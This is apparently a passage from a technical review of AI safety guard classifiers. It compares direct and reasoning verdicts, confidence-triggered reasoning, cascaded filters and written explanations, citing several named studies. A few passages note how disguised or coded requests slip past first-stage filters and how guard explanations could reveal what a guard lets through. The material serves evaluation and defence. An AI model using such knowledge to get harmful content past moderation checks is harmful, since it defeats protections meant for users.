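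On easy pairings, F1 for the AdaGuard version built on Google's Gemma 4 stayed between 85% and 90% at every stage of training, with or without reasoning. On hard pairings, reasoning raised F1 by 7 to 9 points, before training and after the first stage. A version built on Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano gained more, going from 21.8% to 44.9% on hard pairings after training, but it was still wrong very often.

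Many of the policies contain conditions and exceptions. The researchers' example of a complex policy bans coded language that demeans a protected group, but permits academic or journalistic analysis of such language. To apply it, a guard has to work out what the words imply and then whether the writer endorses them, steps that aren't needed to classify a request for help with a burglary.

Reasoning also makes many correct verdicts on difficult content wrong. During training, the researchers compared AdaGuard's verdicts with separate verdicts given without reasoning, in cases where the model had chosen to reason. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. For the Nemotron version, the figures were 20% and 18%.

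Some of those changes are random, because the two verdicts came from separate samples and a few would have differed even if the model had run twice in the same mode. This randomness inflates both figures but leaves the small difference between them roughly unchanged. Breaks must be much rarer on easy text, or F1 there would not have stayed flat.

The labels may also favour reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used language models rather than people to label the unseen-policy test. The models wrote an explanation and a verdict for each pairing, and another model checked them. A guard trained on explanations from the same process may imitate the labelling model more closely when it reasons, especially on hard pairings, where another competent judge might disagree. One person reviewed 82 explanations and agreed with the checking model on 92.7% of its decisions about whether the final verdict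 was correct. This is reassuring about the labels in general, but the sample is too small to establish how good they are on the hard third.

The overall scores for unseen policies are less informative than the split by difficulty. Each text has 6.6 policies on average and counts as a violation if it breaks any of them, so a guard can miss one violation, catch another and still get credit. Many of the texts come from WildGuardTest, XSTest and Aegis, so the unseen-policies row of the first table mostly tests different rules, not different kinds of text.

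DynaGuard gained nothing from reasoning on these policies, and results with other rules are mixed. Reasoning helped one model and hurt another on *GMP*'s changing rules, but it helped Llama considerably on CoSA's unusual rules. Having exceptions that are hard to apply may be a better reason to expect reasoning to help than simply having a supplied policy.

### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Toxic text can be explicit, such as a slur or a threat, or implicit, such as irony, a stereotype or a code word. If reasoning helps with hard judgements, it should help most with implicit toxicity. Two recent studies of toxicity report good results with reasoning on text that contains plenty of both kinds, but neither study compares methods on each kind separately.

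In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on comments from French online forums to write a summary, assess the tone and the kind of toxicity, and give a score from 0 to 10 before its verdict. They tested it on 1,388 comments, half of them toxic.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, not fine-tuned | 77.2% |
| Same, with one example in the prompt | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned to reason, with toxic examples repeated | 82.3% |
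| Same, with increasing weight on the final answer | 85.7% |
| Same, after training on pairs of better and worse answers | 86.5% |

The final model caught 84.9% of toxic comments, up from 65.6%, and passed about as many harmless ones as before, so it got better at telling the two apart and wasn't just flagging more comments.

The gain can't be credited to reasoning alone, because the results include no Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on labels without explanations. The nearest comparison is CamemBERT, a French-language encoder trained on the same comments. It reached 81%, only about a point below the first reasoning version that handled the shortage of toxic examples.

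Much of the remaining gain came from training that gave the reasoning less weight. After each pass through the data, Delaval and colleagues multiplied the weight of the final answer by a fixed factor and divided the weight of the reasoning by the same factor. With their example factor of 5, a word of the answer counts 625 times as much as a word of reasoning by the third and last pass. They credit the 3.4-point gain to verdicts that follow more faithfully from the reasoning, but accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness.

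The new weights may have helped for the simpler reason that some explanations in the training data probably support the wrong label. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations before a person labelled the ambiguous comments, and the researchers kept them even if the person disagreed with the model's verdict.

Their examples suggest that reasoning can help a model decode a pun it can work out from the text, but not a code it has never learned. GPT-4o-mini recognised "Aldophite Laire" as a disguised "Adolf Hitler" by its sound. It failed on a comment about the cost of "teachers and Swedes". Some French forums use "Swedes" as a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, but the model's explanation treated the comment as an ordinary price comparison.

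A model can also detect a hostile tone in its reasoning and then disregard it. One comment listed three French celebrities as "the famous Arabs". The fine-tuned model rated the tone as 80% sarcastic and 70% pejorative, but then described it as neutral to justify a low score and labelled the comment non-toxic. Delaval and colleagues present this as a detailed and relevant analysis.

The other favourable result comes from posts about otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,308 posts about these and other games, in Chinese from Weibo and in English from Reddit, and compared three prompts.

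| Prompt | F1, Weibo | F1, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of toxicity only | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Four reasoning steps | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Definition, plus a reason of under 20 words before each label | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The large apparent gain from asking for a brief reason cannot be attributed to the reason itself. In a separate experiment, the short-reason prompt with no worked examples got exactly the same results as the definition prompt on all ten published measures. Its F1 rose to 0.82 and 0.78 only with five examples. Either the definition prompt also had no examples, in which case the examples probably explain the gain, or someone copied a row of results by mistake.

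The four-step prompt, which is printed without examples, may be the fairer comparison. It beat the definition prompt by 0.02 on Weibo and 0.01 on Reddit. The Reddit sample has only around 90 toxic posts, so a difference of 0.01 is about one post.

Even with the best prompt, the models missed 20% of toxic posts on Weibo and 22% on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues found that the misses often involved words disguised by their sound, abbreviated swearing or insults that only fans would recognise. False alarms more often came from sarcastic complaints about game companies and swearing for emphasis. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish the same analysis for the definition prompt, so it isn't clear which of these errors reasoning caused, removed or did not affect.

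Neither study isolates the effect of language either. The Chinese and English posts in the game study came from different sites, and different models classified them best. Delaval and colleagues' model reasons in French whatever language it reads. Its accuracy was about 80% on Italian, German, Spanish and Chinese text, but they report no verdicts given without reasoning for comparison. The model wrongly explained that an Italian call to kill "sodomites" targeted paedophiles, but it still chose the right label.

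The guard studies also lack results by kind of harm. AdaGuard's unseen policies cover 15 categories, including malware, hate speech and self-harm, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues give one score for all of them. Reasoning could improve classification of hate speech and worsen it for malware, and the single score would not show the difference.

### When a break is a defensible reading

When reasoning changes a right verdict to a wrong one, the new verdict is wrong only according to the test set's label, and test sets follow different rules. Chegini and colleagues told their untrained models to decide whether a text was "safe or unsafe" without defining those words. The models had to apply their own standards and were then scored against the standards of nine test sets.

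Even with reasoning, QwQ-32B flagged 31.8% of the texts labeled harmless in OpenAI Moderation, compared with 10.7% in ToxicChat. One likely reason is that OpenAI's labeling rules cover less content than the model treats as unsafe. In that case, some of the accuracy that other models gained by reasoning came from flagging fewer texts, which brought their answers closer to OpenAI's rules. Stating those rules in the prompt might have helped direct mode just as much.

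SORRY-Bench has the opposite problem because it was originally a test of chatbots' refusals, and a chatbot may have reasons to refuse a request that doesn't violate a particular written policy. A guard that reasons carefully about its policy could allow such a request and be marked wrong. This might account for some of AdaGuard's loss on SORRY-Bench, but the published scores don't include the individual verdicts needed to confirm it.

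Delaval and colleagues describe clear cases of this kind of mismatch. They tested their model on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts adapted from English into other languages, and looked at items where the model's answer differed from the label. In one, the speakers complain in vulgar terms that they couldn't take the metro. RTP-LX labels it toxic, but the researchers see only frustration with no target.

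Another disputed item was the phrase "Article on why girls are bad at math". Delaval and colleagues defend the non-toxic verdict because the phrase contains no personal attack or incitement. But the detailed definition in their prompts lists denigrating stereotypes as toxic, even when they are ironic. If researchers can read the rule in two ways, a model that changes its verdict after reasoning about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

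People also disagree when they work from the same definition. A second annotator rechecked 500 of the French comments and agreed with the first on about 90%. The disagreement was very uneven:

| First annotator's label | Second annotator agreed | Second annotator disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 97% | 3% |
| Non-toxic | 84% | 16% |

Most of the 16% were comments that the second annotator marked only as "maybe" toxic. Delaval and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be expected to score much above 90% on this data. The final model scores 86.5%, which is close to that limit. Many apparent false alarms on borderline comments could be judgments that a careful person would share.

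The labels in the game study look more consistent. Its two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for toxicity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues also relabelled posts from 200 discussions after reading the surrounding conversation, and the new labels matched the old ones with a kappa of 0.91. The few changes mainly involved sarcasm, replies to abuse and unclear references to players or developers. Written reasoning might change the verdict on these posts, but their labels are also the least reliable when based on the post alone.

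For the main safety sets, the best evidence of label errors is the recheck of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, which didn't compare the direct and reasoning modes. In a fairer check, annotators would use the policy to label every item on which the two modes' verdicts differ, without knowing which mode produced which verdict. This would require relatively few labels, because the modes usually agree, and would distinguish real errors from differences of interpretation.

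## When should a classifier skip, shorten or combine its reasoning?

Direct and reasoning modes usually give the same verdict, so when a classifier reasons about every text, most of that reasoning doesn't change the verdict. It may also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Skipping the reasoning on easy text would reduce both problems, but the classifier would have to identify easy text without reasoning first.

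### Predicting which cases need reasoning

AdaGuard judges a text against several policies at once. In automatic mode, it labels each policy as high or low difficulty for that text and writes reasoning only for the high-difficulty ones. For example, it can rule out a malware violation without reasoning and still reason about coded hate speech in the same answer.

The model didn't learn this behaviour from copying examples. After that first stage of training, the version built on Gemma 4 used reasoning for 0.4% of policies and the Nemotron version for none. Kazemi Rad and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each prompt 16 times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score depends on whether the model reasons when its own difficulty label requires it. The model loses 1.5 points if it skips reasoning on a policy marked hard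 in the reference labels.

Another part of the score measures whether the reasoning was useful. Each time the model reasons about a policy, it also gives a fresh direct verdict on the same text and policy, and the score depends on both verdicts.

| Direct verdict | Reasoning verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (a repair) | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
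| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong (a break) | −1.25 |

The published settings imply that a verdict without reasoning earns +1 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. Compared with skipping, reasoning gains 2 points when it corrects a wrong verdict (a repair) and loses 2.25 when it overturns a right one (a break). At the Gemma version's final rates of about 23% repairs and 17% breaks, repairs add 0.46 points per case and breaks subtract 0.38, so they almost cancel. A further adjustment raises the score for repairs with well-argued explanations.

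The comparison with a direct verdict kept the model selective. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed it, the model soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With the comparison but no adjustment for quality, the model used reasoning for 25% of policies and had an F1 of 78.1%, counting each policy separately. With both the comparison and the adjustment, it used reasoning for 37% and reached 80.0%, about the same as the versions that reasoned about every policy.

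| AdaGuard mode | Average F1, all six tests | Output tokens | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 89.3% | 116 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| Automatic | 90.3% | 669 | 7.5 |

Automatic mode had the highest average, but its lead over full reasoning depends on one test, SORRY-Bench. Without it, the averages are 89.7% for full reasoning, 89.2% for automatic mode and 88.6% for direct mode. We would expect this order if automatic mode gets some of the benefit of reasoning with some of the extra computation.

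It still takes almost three times as long as direct mode. A service could use that time to run a larger model instead. Gemma-4-26B, which was not specially trained as a guard, also averaged 90.3% in these tests, with 121 output tokens and 3.9 seconds per item. But it needs much more memory, which matters for a service that runs its guard on small machines.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

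Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, use the model's confidence to choose when to reason. SingGuard, a guard for text and images from Ant Group, starts every answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Its confidence in that label y is:

s = P(y) / [P(safe) + P(unsafe)]

In hybrid mode, the model stops there if s is at or above a threshold. Otherwise it checks the text against each rule in the policy and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model, whereas AdaGuard's choices come from its training. But SingGuard chooses whether to reason once for the whole text, so a single difficult rule triggers reasoning about all of them.

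| SingGuard mode | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Accuracy, changing policies | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (direct) | 87.4% | 87.7% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 87.6% | 87.6% | 73.8% | 0.67 |
| Slow (reasoning) | 87.9% | 87.0% | 74.2% | 7.28 |

Reasoning made little difference on ordinary prompts and slightly lowered the score on replies. It helped most where the rules changed from item to item, adding 2.2 points, of which hybrid mode kept 1.9. If the times were all measured on the same mix of texts, hybrid mode used reasoning on only 4% to 9% of those texts. AdaGuard's automatic mode saved much less time. However, Kazemi Rad and colleagues didn't test SingGuard, so the two methods haven't been compared directly.

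The best threshold depends on how often reasoning repairs and breaks verdicts. Suppose that a direct verdict is right with probability s, and that reasoning corrects a share r of wrong verdicts and spoils a share b of right ones. Reasoning then raises expected accuracy only if (1 − s)r > sb, which means:

s < r / (r + b)

With r at 60% and b at 5%, the model should reason whenever its confidence is below 92%. If b is 20%, the threshold falls to 75%. Developers can estimate both rates by running the model with and without reasoning on a labelled sample. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a two-stage guard for video, instead compares thresholds by the share of videos the fast stage would handle and its accuracy on them. Those two figures don't show whether the slow stage does better on the rest.

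A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that the first stage makes confidently. In Na's later study, a label-only guard for text and images had an error rate of 17.2%. When it referred the less confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, so the referred half must have had an error rate of about 29% and contained about 84% of the mistakes. A perfect second stage would correct those, but the other 16% would never reach it. Bai and colleagues also warn that confidence may be less reliable on text unlike the training data, where a second look would be most useful.

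### Averaging the two scores

A service that can run both modes on every item can combine their scores. Chegini and colleagues found that a simple average of the two worked well for checking answers against documents. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 79.2%, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% in direct mode.

They conclude that averaging recovers the strengths of both modes, but their safety results only partly support this.

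| Model, nine safety sets | Accuracy, better single mode | Accuracy, averaged scores | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 79.0% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.2% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 81.8% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

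Averaging always gave better recall than reasoning alone. Compared with direct mode, it raised recall by at most 1.3 points and lowered it by 3.1 in the largest model. It looks like a good compromise for Qwen2.5-14B, where it kept nearly all of reasoning's accuracy and had slightly better recall than direct mode. Chegini and colleagues' tables include no averaged safety scores for the three models built to reason. Reasoning lowered those models' recall by 18 to 24 points, so they had more recall to regain than most of the models in the table.

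The way the average ranks texts may explain these mixed results. If reasoning gave only scores of 0 or 1, every text it flagged would average at least 0.5 and every text it passed would average at most 0.5, so the direct score would only set the order within each group. This helps when reasoning has cleared harmless texts with high direct scores, because they drop below all the flagged ones. But a plainly harmful text that reasoning has wrongly cleared also drops below them, however high its direct score. Giving the reasoning score less weight would reduce this problem, but also some of the benefit.

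### Asking the model to be certain

A simpler remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were sufficiently certain, and tried minimum certainty levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning, measured at a 1% false-positive rate, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think.

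The instruction must have changed which texts scored highest, because lowering every score equally would not have raised recall. The models may have written less confident arguments against borderline harmless texts. The instruction made less difference in direct mode.

Chegini and colleagues report that direct mode still did better overall, but the gap can be small. K2-Think's 55.0% is higher than the 49.4% it scored on ToxicChat in direct mode without the instruction. But the 90% level was one of several they tried on the same test data, so an operator who picks a level in advance may gain less.

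### Reasoning in training but not in use

A developer can also train a guard on explanations and then have it give only labels. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on about 812,000 examples. For each example, the large language model GLM-5.1 wrote an explanation and three labels: the user's intent, the kind of risk and the safety verdict. In use, DT-Guard writes only the labels, in that order. It therefore still writes a few words of intermediate judgement before its verdict, which is more than LeanGuard does.

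The model first trains on examples with and without explanations. It then answers each training item three times. If it is wrong all three times, it gets more training on that item with an explanation. If it is right only once or twice, it gets preference training on its right and wrong answers, much as in GuardReasoner's second stage.

| Training | Average F1 without reasoning in use |
|---|---|
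| Labels only | 85.6% |
| Explanations for every example | 82.8% |
| Explanations for half the examples | 84.0% |
| Explanations for all borderline examples and half the others | 86.0% |
| The same, plus more training on items it always got wrong | 86.4% |
| The same, plus preference training | 87.8% |

Training on explanations alone made direct verdicts worse. Recall on the HarmBench requests fell from 99% to 67%, judging by the drop in F1, although every version caught all the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the format the model learned and the one it had to use. This result supports the same explanation for why Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama gave poor direct verdicts.

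The final score is two points above that of Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard twice the size, but explanations account for little of that lead. The best mixture beat labels alone by 0.4 points, which may be noise, and preference training added 1.4. Liu, Miao and colleagues didn't apply preference training to the label-only model, which might have improved just as much.

In Nvidia's *Safety Through Reasoning*, a simple half-and-half mixture made the dual-mode Llama's direct verdicts 1.5 points better than those of a label-only model, whereas in DT-Guard it made direct verdicts 1.6 points worse. One possible reason is that the mode marker in the Nvidia prompts stops the two formats from interfering with each other, but the models and training data also differ.

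Written reasoning helped the dual-mode Llama mainly on CoSA's unusual policies, where it scored 86.5% with reasoning and 83.2% without. The Nvidia researchers therefore suggest running such a guard in direct mode by default and switching to reasoning when the policy is new or has changed. The operator knows when the policy changes, so this rule doesn't require estimating how difficult each text is.

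One-sentence reasoning is a compromise for operators who need to handle unusual policies quickly. It is less accurate on those policies than full-length reasoning, but additional training data recovered most of the loss. When the researchers added dialogues in which a chatbot had to stay on an assigned topic, the one-sentence Llama's average on custom policies rose from 85.4% to 87.6%, close to the 87.8% that the full-length version scored without those dialogues. A full-length version trained with them reached 89.3%, so longer reasoning still had some advantage.

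### Filtering before reasoning

OpenAI limits reasoning by topic. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the relevant content, and a slower internal model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed policy. Even with such measures, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

A cascade can meet a strict limit on false alarms that its reasoning model could not meet alone. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The first classifier passes 95 of the harmful messages and 2,000 harmless ones to the reasoning model, which therefore reads only about 2% of the traffic. If the reasoning model catches 80% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the system catches 76 harmful messages and raises 100 false alarms. The system's false-positive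 rate is then 0.1%, compared with 5% for the reasoning model on the messages it receives.

However, the reasoning model never receives the five harmful messages that the first classifier missed, so the system can't catch more than 95 even if the reasoning model makes no mistakes. This is why OpenAI uses first-stage classifiers with high recall and accepts that they will send on many harmless messages. In SingGuard's hybrid mode, an uncertain "safe" label also triggers reasoning, so the model can still correct a miss.

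The missed messages are also likely to be the ones where reasoning would have helped most. A small classifier can easily recognise a request that names a pathogen, but it may overlook one that uses a code word or describes the pathogen indirectly. Checking a random sample of the unreviewed messages wouldn't reveal much, because in this example a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five. Operators would learn more by checking messages that scored just below the first classifier's threshold, or by writing disguised requests to test that classifier.

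OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user receives the reply, and intervenes if it finds a problem. The user doesn't have to wait for the check, but may read harmful content before it finishes. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Where the policy is stable and such examples exist, a second direct classifier may work better for review than a reasoning model.

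### Written reasons for an audit

Some services want written reasons even if writing them doesn't improve accuracy. Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's chain-of-thought to see how it applied their policy. SingGuard's slow mode is easier to check, because it marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable and is trained to give evidence. A moderator who handles an appeal can see which rule the guard applied and check whether the evidence is in the post.

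These checks are useful even if the written reasons had no effect on the verdict. If a post contains the threat the guard model describes, and the rules ban threats, removing the post is justified however the model reached its decision.

Finding the cause of a mistake is harder. Suppose a guard flags the question about killing a frozen Python process because of the word "kill", but writes that the user may be planning to sabotage a computer system. A developer who believed this explanation might rewrite the policy on hacking, and the guard would keep flagging harmless uses of "kill".

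SingGuard is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it writes its first label before its reasoning. Bai and colleagues warn that the reasoning may simply rationalise that label. In reinforcement learning, they reward the final answer but exclude the first word of the output from the update, so that the final label can more easily differ from the first. The share of first labels that the slow mode reverses, and how many of those reversals are correct, would show how well this works.

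If reasoning doesn't improve the verdict, a service can save time by generating explanations only for blocked texts or appeals. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a guard designed for this. One set of added weights produces the verdict in a single pass, and another turns the stored hidden states into readable text on request. The explanation starts from the same hidden states as the verdict, but different weights generate it, so it may omit whatever determined the verdict.

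An auditor can test a guard's explanation by changing the text. If the explanation for flagging a post is that it contains a slur, the auditor can remove the slur and run the guard again. If the guard still flags the post and nothing else in it breaks the rules, the explanation was at best incomplete. Services may want to keep such explanations internal, since Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to work out what a guard will let through.
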